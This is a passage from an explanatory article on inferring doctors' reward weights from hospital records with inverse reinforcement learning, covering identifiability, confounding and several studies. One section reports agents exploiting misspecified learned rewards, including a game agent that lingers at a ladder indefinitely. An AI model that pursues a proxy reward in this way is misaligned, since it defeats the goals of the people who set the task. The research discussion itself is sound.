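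There are too many histories to store a separate number for each, so recurrent neural networks estimate both Q and μ. Bica and colleagues train each network for 20,000 updates and allow up to 50 rounds of new reward weights.

This procedure doesn't need to start near the doctors' policy, because the forecasting model can produce a forecast for any action. It also makes only one forecast from each recorded history, so it doesn't have to simulate a long course of treatment in which each forecast depends on the one before. But the problem that Lee and colleagues met partly remains, now in the forecasting model. Measuring a policy of always waiting requires forecasts of what would happen without treatment to patients whom doctors almost always treated. After several visits of waiting, a patient's history may also be unlike any of the recorded histories from which the network that estimates μ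 learned.

The algorithm updates the weights using the unchanged projection step, then returns the weights whose policy came closest to the doctors' feature expectations. Bica and colleagues say these weights will be similar to the doctors' true ones, which they support with experiments but do not prove. Forecasting does not remove the weakness shown in the three-policy example, where the weights depended on policies the doctor had rejected.

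### Using an average as the next visit

The forecast φ(h, a) is an average, but the algorithm adds it to the history as if it were what the patient's next measurements would actually be. Suppose that after treatment, half of patients have side effects of 0.2 and half have side effects of 1.0. The forecast is 0.6, which is true of nobody. The best next step depends on how the patient actually responded, as these invented values show:

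| Side effects after treatment | Value of treating again | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 (the average) | −0.9 | −0.8 |

A doctor who sees the result will treat again in the first case and wait in the second, for an average value of −0.6. The algorithm evaluates only a patient at 0.6, for whom waiting is better, and gets −0.8. It undervalues the original treatment because it leaves out the doctor's ability to respond to the result. The same error affects μ-learning, which uses the policy's single response to the average patient instead of its separate responses to the two possible results.

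Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out when an average is good enough. *Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) develops an approach for evaluating a fixed policy in random environments, which requires values to be a linear function of the features describing the situation. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) extends this work to the search for a good policy. It shows that using the average loses nothing compared with using the full range of outcomes if the algorithm learns linear values for situations, and proves that this result does not carry over to learning values for actions. In the table above, the error appears even though both columns are linear in side effects.

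Counterfactual IRL learns action values with non-linear networks, so these guarantees do not cover it. How much this matters depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are. In the simulation Bica and colleagues used for testing, random variation in tumour volume has a standard deviation of 0.1, while each recent treatment reduces it by 2.5. Actual outcomes are therefore very close to the average, and the simulation hardly tests this weakness. Intensive care is less predictable. Lee and colleagues describe sepsis as highly random and built uncertainty estimates into their imitation network for that reason.

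### Recovering known weights in a simulation

Researchers can check inferred weights directly only when they know the true ones, so Bica and colleagues created a simulated doctor. In the simulation, tumour volume and side effects at each visit depend on the previous five visits. A patient's course ends when the tumour disappears, when either measurement reaches its upper limit, or after 20 visits. They trained the doctor by reinforcement learning on a reward with known weights, then made its choices partly random and recorded 10,000 courses of treatment.

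In the main test, the true weights were −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects, with γ = 0.99. The researchers ran each method ten times. Counterfactual IRL came closest to the true weights. A method that used the full history but made its forecasts with an ordinary recurrent network also found the right trade-off, although its weights varied much more between runs. A method that used only the patient's current measurements failed to recover the weights. Lee and colleagues' method could not be compared because it has no readable weights.

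Both comparison methods used the same reward components as counterfactual IRL, but predicted the next history without correcting for confounding. The method limited to current measurements also ignored the history when choosing actions. The results suggest that correcting for confounding made the weights more stable, and that using the history was necessary to get the trade-off right. Bica and colleagues graph the recovered weights for only this one pair and give no figures for the size of the errors. Because there were two components and the overall size of the weights was fixed by convention, each run had to recover only one ratio.

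They give more detail on how well the learned policies performed. In the main test, the policy from counterfactual IRL collected a total reward of −2.89, compared with −2.72 for the simulated doctor. It matched 81.8 per cent of the doctor's actions, against 62.5 to 77.8 per cent for the other methods. Perfect matching was out of reach, since the doctor's choices were partly random and the learned policy always makes the same choice for the same history. The results in other settings were more mixed:

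| Discount factor | True weights (tumour, side effects) | Simulated doctor | Counterfactual IRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.3, −0.7 | −2.72 | −2.89 | −3.23 |
| 0.99 | −0.7, −0.3 | −3.61 | −3.92 | −4.10 |
| 0.99 | −0.5, −0.5 | −2.81 | −3.41 | −3.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.3, −0.7 | −2.65 | −2.79 | −3.95 |
| 0.5 | −0.7, −0.3 | −2.36 | −2.91 | −3.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −3.97 | −4.27 | −4.35 |

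Counterfactual IRL did best in all six settings. It fell short of the doctor by 5 to 9 per cent in four of them, but by more than 20 per cent in the other two. The test of weight recovery used one of its better settings.

The simulation also favoured the method because the researchers trained the doctor to maximise exactly the kind of reward the method is designed to recover, a weighted sum of the next visit's measurements with constant weights and a discount factor known to the analyst. The records contained all the information the doctor used, and the doctor's random choices provided overlap. The experiment shows that the method can recover a trade-off when its assumptions hold, but it did not test whether real doctors behave like the simulated one.

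### Antibiotics in intensive care

Bica and colleagues then applied the method to 6,631 patients from MIMIC-III who received antibiotics in intensive care. Reducing the patient's temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The learned policy matched 83.4 per cent of the doctors' actions, compared with 70.1 to 77.5 per cent for the other methods.

They consider the weights consistent with clinical practice. Fever and a raised white-cell count are among the few signs of a body-wide inflammatory response, which may mean that sepsis is developing. Leaving a serious infection untreated is often more dangerous than giving unnecessary antibiotics, so doctors prescribe them when they see these signs, and they decide when to stop partly by checking whether both measurements have returned to normal.

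This explanation makes the weights harder to read as goals. In it, the doctor uses temperature to judge whether there is an infection, and wants to cure the infection. The doctor might place little value on lowering the temperature for its own sake, and would not be satisfied with a drug that removed the fever but left the bacteria. If no component measures the infection itself, the method can only put the weight on its visible signs. Bica and colleagues say only that the model identifies the factors that drive the doctors' decisions.

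Agreement with accepted practice is also an awkward test for an auditing method, which is meant partly to find doctors whose priorities differ from the guidelines. If the weights had disagreed with the guidelines, a reader could not have told whether the doctors were unusual or the method had failed.

The 83.4 per cent accuracy also does not establish that the method recovered the right weights. The policy predicts the doctors' choices fairly well, but many sets of weights can lead to the same choices, as they did for the doctor who always followed policy B. The policy was compared only with other IRL methods. Comparing it with a plain imitation of the doctors, or with a rule that always picked the most common action, would have shown how much of the accuracy depended on having the right reward.

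### Replacing the straight line with a curve

A linear reward has a particular problem with vital signs. If a lower temperature is better, then under a linear reward it is always better, even when the patient is dangerously cold. Bica and colleagues suggest that experts could define suitable non-linear components by hand. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, learn the shapes from the data. Their reward is a generalised additive model:

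reward = f₁(next temperature) + f₂(next blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can inspect on its own graph. Each component no longer has a single weight, because the value of one more degree depends on the patient's temperature.

Chang and colleagues learn the curves by training two models together. One generates treatment decisions, and the other is trained to distinguish them from the doctors' decisions using the forecast or recorded results. The first model is trained until the second can barely distinguish the two. The reward is the part of the second model that scores the patient's next measurements. As in counterfactual IRL, a forecasting model predicts the outcomes of actions that doctors did not take, with reweighting to correct for confounding.

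They also ran Bica and colleagues' method for comparison in a simulation of sepsis, which makes this something close to an independent test. The simulation has four vital signs, eight combinations of treatments and 1,440 possible states. Chang and colleagues gave the methods the simulation's true rules in place of a forecasting model, so errors in forecasting played no part. These are the total rewards at γ = 0.9:

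| Method | When the true reward is linear | When the true reward is curved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 1.708 | −0.883 |
| Counterfactual IRL | 1.629 | −7.637 |
| Chang and colleagues, linear version | 1.698 | −6.449 |
| Chang and colleagues, additive version | 1.682 | −0.894 |

Counterfactual IRL came within 5 per cent of the expert's performance when the true reward was linear, but did very badly when it was not. Chang and colleagues do not report how close its weights were to the true ones, so their test measures its performance but does not show whether it can recover the weights.

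The paper does report how far the learned reward was from the true one for the linear version of its own method. At γ = 0.5, with a truly linear reward, the learned policy collected a reward of 0.343 against the expert's 0.345, a difference smaller than the reported margin of error. Yet the learned weight for glucose had the wrong sign, so the learned reward fell as glucose rose, when it should have risen. An analyst who judged the learned reward by its policy's performance would have had no reason to suspect the error.

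The same thing seems to happen with real patients, although nobody knows their doctors' true reward. Chang and colleagues studied 9,404 intensive-care stays in which patients received treatment for low blood pressure, with four levels each of fluids and vasopressors. They compared linear and additive versions of their own method, but did not run Bica and colleagues' algorithm on these records. They reported that the policy from the linear reward matched 74.8 per cent of doctors' actions, compared with 74.7 per cent for the additive reward and 72.0 per cent for plain imitation.

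The two rewards with almost identical accuracy differed greatly in which patient states they rewarded. The additive reward rose as average arterial pressure climbed above 65 and fell above 100, which fits the normal range. It also fell as lactate, a sign of poor circulation, went above 2. The linear reward increased with higher lactate, lower systolic blood pressure and a lower level of consciousness, none of which a doctor treating low blood pressure would want. Its policy prescribed only fluids, though the doctors also used vasopressors.

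Chang and colleagues think that the linear model reverses the signs of some weights because measurements are correlated. When a straight line fits one measurement badly, the model can compensate by changing the weight on another. They also argue that a policy's accuracy is a poor guide to the reward, because accuracy is measured only in situations that the doctors' decisions produced, and because training aids unrelated to the reward can make a policy accurate.

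Their own method relies on one of these aids, keeping the policy close to a direct imitation of the doctors early in training. Without this, the accuracy of the additive version falls from 74.7 to 12.9 per cent. Lee and colleagues also needed to start near the doctors' behaviour. Forecasts may have removed this requirement for Bica and colleagues' algorithm, but not for every method that uses them.

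The additive curves have faults too. They give a high reward to a systolic pressure of around 200 and to low blood oxygen. Chang and colleagues call these artefacts, and attribute the blood pressure one to the type of model, whose curves stay flat at the extremes. They are probably right, but their judgement relies on medical knowledge from outside the method. When a curve is surprising, an analyst needs an independent way to tell an artefact from an odd preference that doctors really have.

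### Later clinical work

Researchers still apply IRL to hospital records, mostly in other forms, but no independent team appears to have repeated the antibiotics study. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) run IRL twice on intensive-care data. After the first run, they remove courses of treatment that differ greatly from what most doctors did, then infer the doctors' priorities again from the rest. The benefit of removing these cases varies by disease and demographic group. Because this approach treats the consensus as the standard of good care, it is better suited to finding unusual decisions than to investigating whether the usual practice is wrong.

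*Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) uses IRL alongside imitation methods to compare the care that different groups of patients receive. Its learned policy predicts which treatment the same patient would have received as a member of a different group. The paper calls this prediction "counterfactual", whereas Bica and colleagues use the word for forecasts of how a different treatment would have affected the patient.

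Other work looks beyond doctors' actions for evidence about the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still describes reward design as a challenge in medicine, because clinical outcomes have many dimensions. Its method learns from comparisons between courses of treatment, so the recorded decisions do not have to be perfect.

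## When does behaviour fail to settle the weights?

In several of the examples so far, more than one set of weights fitted the same behaviour. Researchers call this partial identifiability. The rewards that fit the data are known as the feasible set, and more data of the same kind may never reduce this set to a single reward.

Rescaling the weights is harmless, because fixing their overall size by convention removes the ambiguity. Ambiguity from other changes is harder to remove and can make published weights misleading.

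### Components that move together

Suppose a doctor's records include two side effects, nausea and fatigue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With every existing treatment the two are always equal. The doctor cares only about nausea, with a weight of −0.3. These invented figures show how four sets of weights would score an existing drug and a new one:

| Weight on nausea | Weight on fatigue | Existing drug (both 0.6) | New drug (nausea 0.1, fatigue 0.6) |
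|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.105 |
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.18 | +0.27 |

For any patient on the existing drugs, every pair of weights that adds up to −0.3 gives the same reward, so a million more records would not help an analyst choose between the pairs. The last row even suggests that the doctor likes fatigue. The weights in the four rows give different rewards only for the new drug, which is where a hospital might most want to use them.

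The ambiguity can also spread to other components. If the doctor's weight on the tumour is −0.7, the sizes of the weights in each of the first three rows add up to 1. In the last row they add up to 2.2, so rescaling them to add up to 1 changes the tumour weight to −0.32, although the tumour is not tied to either side effect.

Components are more often closely related than identical, like fuel use and travel time in the Roadworld simulation. The data may then slightly favour one way of splitting the weight between them, but a small error elsewhere can change that split a lot.

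### Moving a reward from one visit to another

An analyst can also change the timing of a reward without affecting behaviour. Let s be the patient's situation at one visit and s′ the situation at the next. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ (capital phi) is any function of the situation, called the potential. Over a course of treatment, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

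Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, and no treatment can change that. (If the course ends, the potential must be zero at the end.)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a doctor has a weight of −0.7 on tumour volume at the next visit. Using current tumour volume as the potential adds 0.9 to that weight, making it +0.2, and puts a weight of −1 on current volume. The +0.2 alone would suggest that the doctor wants the tumour to grow, but the same volume counts again one visit later as current volume, with its weight of −1 discounted by 0.9. Its total effect is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, as before.

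Counterfactual IRL uses only forecasts for the next visit as components, so it cannot produce this pair of weights. An analyst who added current tumour volume as a component, perhaps to make the reward more realistic, would reintroduce the problem.

Reward can also move between the possible results of an action without changing behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. If a treatment leaves half of patients with side effects of 0.2 and half with 1.0, a penalty equal to the side effects averages 0.6. A flat penalty of 0.6 leads to the same decisions. If a better drug produced the milder result in 60 per cent of patients, the first penalty would average 0.52, but the flat penalty would still be 0.6.

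### How much ambiguity remains

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. The answer depends on how the analyst assumes the expert chooses actions.

Some experts make mistakes in a regular way, as in Bayesian IRL, where better actions are more likely, or in maximum causal entropy IRL. If the assumed formula for these mistakes is exactly right, the behaviour determines the reward except for shaping and the movement of reward between possible results. All the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order, so the ambiguity does no harm while the setting stays the same. If the expert always chooses the best action, the remaining rewards agree about which policies are best but can disagree about the order of the others. Such disagreement is possible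 in every setting except one with a single situation and two actions.

These results concern the reward as a whole. Finding the separate weights on nausea and fatigue is a further problem, because all four rows of the table give the same reward as long as the two side effects stay equal. An analyst could therefore identify the reward perfectly and still not know the weights.

The guarantee also fails when someone uses the reward in a new setting. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. Two rewards that are indistinguishable at one discount factor can be at distance 1 at another, however close the two discount factors are. Small changes in how patients respond to treatment can have the same effect.

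In the tumour example, adding −100 times the shaping term to the doctor's original weight of −0.7 gives a weight of −90.7 on the next visit's tumour and +100 on the current tumour. At γ = 0.90 the total effect is still −90.7 + 0.90 × 100 = −0.7. At γ = 0.91 it is −90.7 + 0.91 × 100 = +0.3, so an agent trained on these weights would prefer larger tumours.

This also explains how an analyst can go wrong by assuming γ = 0.91 when doctors actually use 0.90. A doctor with the original weight and a doctor with the two enormous weights behave identically, so the analyst must give the same answer for both. At 0.91 their rewards for the tumour are nearly opposite, so that answer must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Skalse and Abate use this kind of argument to prove that the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 when the discount factor or the patients' responses are even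 slightly wrong.

This is a worst-case result, and it allows rewards that few people would consider plausible. The error can be much smaller when the reward has a few named components and the size of the weights is limited. Suppose that treating a patient worsens side effects by 0.6 and shrinks the tumour by 0.2 at the next visit, then shrinks the tumour by 0.5 at the visit after that. Suppose also that the doctor is indifferent between treating and waiting. With the correct γ of 0.9, the tumour weight is 0.48 after scaling. Assuming a γ of 0.8 would give 0.50, and assuming 0.5 would give 0.57. Analysts can repeat this check with their own data, and it is more informative than the theorem about a particular set of weights.

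### A wrong model of the expert's choices

Besides the discount factor, an analyst can also be wrong about how the expert chooses actions, and Skalse and Abate ask which of these errors are tolerable. If the analyst needs the correct ranking of all policies, the Bayesian formula still works when the value for the expert's consistency, α, is wrong, but not under any other error. If the analyst needs only the best policies, the formula works for any expert who takes every action with nonzero probability and the best action with the highest probability. A model in which the expert always chooses the best action fails under any error.

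Many doctors might meet the condition about best actions, since it allows almost any pattern of mistakes. But it excludes a doctor with a systematic bias, who in some situations usually picks an inferior treatment. Such biases are common. Skalse and Abate point to extensive evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, steeply at first and more gently later, so no single γ describes their discounting.

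Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. If two options differ by 1 on a single component and α = 1, a doctor with a weight of +0.01 chooses the higher option 50.25 per cent of the time, and a doctor with a weight of −0.01 chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. They add that their proof relies on experts who are nearly indifferent to everything, and that an analyst could reasonably exclude such experts by setting a minimum size for the reward.

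The experimental results are less discouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested IRL with several models of human behaviour from psychology. In those tests, a wrong model could cause large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

### Preferences or irrationality?

An analyst might hope to avoid choosing a model of the expert by learning it from the same behaviour as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into choices. Many different pairs explain the same behaviour. For the doctor who always follows policy B, they include:

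- The doctor has weights of −0.45 on the tumour and −0.55 on side effects, and chooses the best policy.
- The doctor has weights of +0.45 and +0.55, and always chooses the worst policy.
- The doctor has no preferences and follows B out of habit.

Each pair predicts the same choice for every patient, so no amount of observation can separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do (Occam's razor), doesn't help, because the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, and the third is simpler than either. The person making the choices probably has real preferences and a complicated mixture of biases. That explanation takes longer to describe than any of the three, so a rule that favours simplicity would count against it.

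The usual response is to add assumptions that don't come from the observed behaviour. For example, we can reasonably assume that doctors don't want to harm their patients, which rules out the second explanation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues made a similar assumption when they required all weights on values to be positive. Another approach is to learn the model of behaviour separately from the reward. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this but, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that it poses significant practical challenges.

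Habit is harder to rule out. A doctor who follows a hospital protocol without thinking may behave exactly like one who weighs every case. The inferred weights then describe the trade-off built into the protocol. An auditor could still find that interesting but would learn little from it about the doctor.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that behaviour cannot settle the weights without further assumptions, though sensible assumptions may still lead to the right answers. If two analysts disagree about whether doctors are biased or simply have unusual priorities, they need other evidence, such as interviews or what the doctors do after someone points out a mistake.

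### When a means looks like an end

A doctor might order scans only because they lead to better treatment. An analyst who sees many scans could mistakenly give scans a weight of their own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an agent can behave very badly when its reward includes even a small mistake of this kind.

The example has three states. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the end, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step.

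With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends 1 step in 102 at the means and 1 at the end, so its average reward is (100 − 1)/102 = 0.97. An agent that stays at the means forever averages −1, the worst possible result. If the learned reward gives the means +1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, while moving on appears to earn (100 + 1)/102 = 0.99. An agent maximising the learned reward therefore stays at the means forever, even though the learned reward for the means is only a hundredth of that for the end.

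Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as replacing part of each state's reward with the state's value, which is the future reward a person expects from there. They prove that any fixed degree of replacement, however small, leads to the worst result in this example if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, replacing just over 2 per cent leads to that result.

They also show how a learning method can make this mistake. Suppose people compare single steps by considering what will probably follow, while the method assumes that they consider only the immediate reward. The learned reward then equals the value of each state plus a constant, so the method treats every useful means as an end.

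Shaping also adds value to intermediate states, but it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. So an agent gains nothing overall by lingering or going in circles. Marklund and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with this safe way of rewarding progress.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat, but leave a general proof to future work. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

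Counterfactual IRL is less prone to this mistake because it takes later visits into account. If recovery is a component and the forecasts are good, the benefit of a scan can appear as better recovery. The mistake can still occur when the components leave out the actual goal, as they may have in the antibiotics study.

### Reporting every reward that fits

One response to ambiguity is to report the whole feasible set. For the doctor who always follows B, this is every tumour weight from 1/3 to 0.6. Suppose a hospital is considering three new policies, with totals for tumour volume and side effects of D = (3, 5), E = (1, 8) and F = (6, 2). D is at least as good as E for every weight in the range. But D is better than F only if the tumour weight is above 0.5, so the doctor's behaviour cannot settle that comparison.

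In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend that anyone who needs a single answer choose the one with the smallest worst-case error. For a quantity that could lie anywhere in a range, this is the midpoint. The estimate of the doctor's tumour weight would be 0.47, with an error of at most 0.13.

In an example of the method, a simulated person, Alice, gives rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback (demonstrations and comparisons) narrow the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is 0.20 and cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. An analyst who picked any reward that fitted the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

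The range includes negative numbers, so the feedback does not even show which policy Alice prefers. Anyone given only the estimate of 0.20 would probably think that it did. The experiment also used exact policies and exact environment rules, so a real application would have further uncertainty from limited data.

### Learning from imperfect experts

Experts who make different mistakes can narrow the feasible set. Suppose a second doctor has the same priorities as the first but follows policy A, and we know that A's total weighted penalty is at most 0.5 higher than the best policy's. If the tumour weight has size a, A's total is 3 − 5a higher than B's. The difference is at most 0.5 only if a is at least 0.5, so the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.6.

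Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this idea for cases where no expert is optimal. For each expert, they find all the rewards under which the behaviour is within a stated limit of optimal. They then keep only the rewards that fit every expert.

The tests of counterfactual IRL used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 shortcuts. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew just one shortcut and provided 100 recorded journeys. The error measure was how far the truly best policy fell short of the best possible score under the recovered reward, so zero is perfect. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to give higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often.

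The result shows that a group of poor demonstrators can together reveal a good policy, but it doesn't show that the method finds the right weights. Kim and colleagues still need an extra rule to choose from the feasible set, and they pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline.

The method also needs a limit on how far each expert may fall short of the best policy. If the second doctor's choice could really fall short by up to 1, the tumour weight could be as low as 0.4, and the stated limit of 0.5 would wrongly exclude weights from 0.4 to 0.5. When these limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting them while checking performance on held-back data. For doctors, setting a limit means judging the quality of their decisions in advance, which may be what an auditor wants to find out.

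### Asking questions that separate the weights

An analyst who can ask questions does not have to wait for informative behaviour. In the example of nausea and fatigue, the analyst could ask whether a drug with nausea of 0.1 and fatigue of 0.6 is better than one with the figures reversed. Someone who cares only about nausea will choose the first, and someone who cares only about fatigue the second. No existing pair of drugs presents this choice, so the analyst has to invent it.

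Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, automate the search for such questions in robotics. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the distribution and keep a varied selection.
2. Work out how the robot would best behave under each set.
3. Find the pair of behaviours whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most, and ask a person which is better.
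4. Update the distribution with the answer.

An outer search also changes the environment, for example by replacing grass with gravel on a delivery route, to find the setting where the question would be most informative. The method's full name is Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design, where "counterfactual" means imagining that different weights are the true ones.

Tung and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated users in each of three tasks, measuring the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of component values. This is a demanding test for correlated components, because the grid includes values that might rarely occur together. The final correlations were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying a cup across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food. A method that based its queries on variations of its current best guess levelled off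 at around 0.6. Removing either the search over environments or the imagined weights worsened or delayed the results.

They then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task. The median correlations were:

| Method | Table task | Delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random behaviours in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

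The differences from CRED were all statistically significant, except the one with random behaviours in the table task. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. But the researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so as to have a true reward to compare with. The study shows that people can communicate a preference they have been given, but their own preferences might be vaguer or change as they answer.

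CRED learns from comparisons, so it cannot work from old records alone. A hospital could still infer a range of weights from its records, then ask its doctors about hypothetical patients for whom different weights in that range would lead to different treatments. The doctors' answers might not match what they do on a busy ward, but a mismatch would be worth investigating.

### What a published weight can claim

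An inferred weight describes how an expert trades one component against another, provided the analyst has correctly assumed how the expert chooses, the discount factor and the forecasts. A useful report would state those assumptions, give the range of weights that fit the behaviour about equally well, and show how far that range moves under other plausible assumptions.

With that information, readers can use the weights to predict choices in the same setting and can say that two doctors have different priorities if the doctors' ranges do not overlap. They need more evidence to apply the weights to a new drug, another hospital or a different discount factor, and still more to conclude that a doctor values a component for its own sake.

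In the antibiotics study, the larger weight on temperature does not establish that doctors pay more attention to it than to the white-cell count, since both can reflect the same infection. To support that claim, an analyst would have to shift some of the weight from temperature to the white-cell count, recompute the best policy, and show that the new policy predicts the doctors' prescriptions clearly less well.

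## What if the records omit what the expert saw, or the expert's priorities changed?

Counterfactual IRL assumes no hidden confounders and that the doctor's weights stay constant. Both assumptions can easily fail in hospital data. A doctor may notice that a patient is frail without writing it down, and may become more cautious over the years.

### The missing tail light

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates hidden confounding with a driver following another car. When the front car brakes, its tail light comes on and the driver slows down. Otherwise the driver accelerates. A drone films the driver's actions and the distance between the cars, but not the tail light.

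| Front car | Driver's action | Resulting distance | Distance after the opposite action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slows down | Good | Bad |
| Does not brake | Accelerates | Good | Bad |

The front car brakes half the time. If a good distance is worth α, the driver earns α every time. The analyst has only the two middle columns, in which a good distance follows both actions, so both seem to work every time. Under standard IRL, any policy then appears to match the driver. But a policy of always accelerating earns only 0.5α, because it is wrong whenever the front car brakes.

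Without the tail light, no policy could earn more than 0.5α, since every choice is right half the time. But IRL leads its user to believe, wrongly, that the policy is as good as the driver's. Bareinboim and colleagues contrast this with a version in which the distance depends only on the driver's action. In that version, accelerating is always right, and the driver does it 90 per cent of the time. Copying the driver earns 0.9α, while IRL earns α because it can correct the driver's lapses.

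### How a hidden factor distorts the weights

The driving example has only one component, so it cannot show what happens to a trade-off. Suppose a doctor has weights of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects, and half the patients are frail. The doctor can see this, but the records do not mention it. These are invented outcomes:

| Patients | If treated (tumour, side effects) | If not treated | Doctor's choice |
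|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 | Treat |
| Frail | 0.4, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.2 | Wait |

Treatment scores −0.37 for robust patients and −0.58 for frail ones, while waiting scores −0.55 for both. The doctor makes the better choice for every patient, treating those who are robust and waiting with those who are frail.

The two groups look identical in the records. All the treated patients were robust, so the analyst predicts side effects of only 0.3 for anyone who receives treatment. The analyst also sees that the doctor treated half of the patients. If the doctor is more likely to choose better options, as maximum-entropy IRL assumes, an even split means that the two options are equally good. Treatment appears to shrink the tumour by 0.3 and worsen side effects by 0.1, so the options tie only if side effects matter three times as much as the tumour. The analyst therefore reports weights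 of −0.25 for the tumour and −0.75 for side effects, although the doctor cares more than twice as much about the tumour as about side effects.

The overlap assumption appears to hold in the records because patients with the same recorded history receive different treatments, but the hidden factor causes all of that variation.

Better forecasts would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a randomised trial showed that treatment causes side effects of 0.65 on average. The options would then tie at a tumour weight of 0.6, which is closer to the true 0.7 but still wrong, because the doctor never decides for an average patient. If the records included frailty, the doctor's choices would be consistent with any tumour weight between 0.25 and 0.73.

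### When an imitator can still match the expert

Researchers in causal imitation learning study when a program can match an expert who had more information. Bareinboim and colleagues start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. In the driving example, arrows run from the front car's braking to both the driver's action and the distance. The route from the action back through the braking to the distance is a backdoor path, which links the action and the distance even if the action has no effect on the distance.

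An imitator can match the expert if at least one of these conditions holds for every action:

- The recorded information that the imitator uses blocks every backdoor path between the action and the outcome.
- The action no longer affects the outcome once the imitator has chosen the later actions.

The imitator then only has to copy how often the expert takes each action given that information. The drone footage meets neither condition, but footage that included the tail light would meet the first. For the second, suppose a patient's triage category affects recovery only through the treatment it leads to. If the imitator chooses the treatment from a scan and ignores the category, mistakes in the category don't affect recovery.

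Using more of the recorded information can make imitation worse, because some variables create misleading links between actions and outcomes. Bareinboim and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random simulated models for each of four diagrams. In one diagram, the average gap between the imitator and the expert was 0.04 per cent with only the information their conditions selected and 0.13 per cent with everything available. Both gaps are small, though the models were not designed to be difficult. In another diagram, the conditions showed that imitation was impossible, but the standard methods still produced a policy.

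The IRL version is a game in which the imitator chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the reward that makes that policy look worst compared with the expert. For a linear reward, the opponent chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the imitator does at least as well as the expert under those weights, it does so under every set of weights the opponent could have chosen.

Under this version's stricter condition, the imitator must drop any information it does not need to block the backdoor paths, so that the results of each candidate policy can be calculated from the records. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang, Di and Bareinboim, 2023) studied a more general search over all policies whose results can be calculated from the records. In a simulation by Bareinboim and colleagues, causal IRL used partial knowledge of the reward to outperform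 the expert, while standard IRL performed worse than the expert.

This helps an auditor less than it helps an engineer, because the opponent's weights are a worst case, not an estimate of the expert's priorities. The causal diagram also has to come from outside knowledge, and the guarantee fails if the diagram leaves out an important arrow.

### Information that only the expert has, and noise that nobody sees

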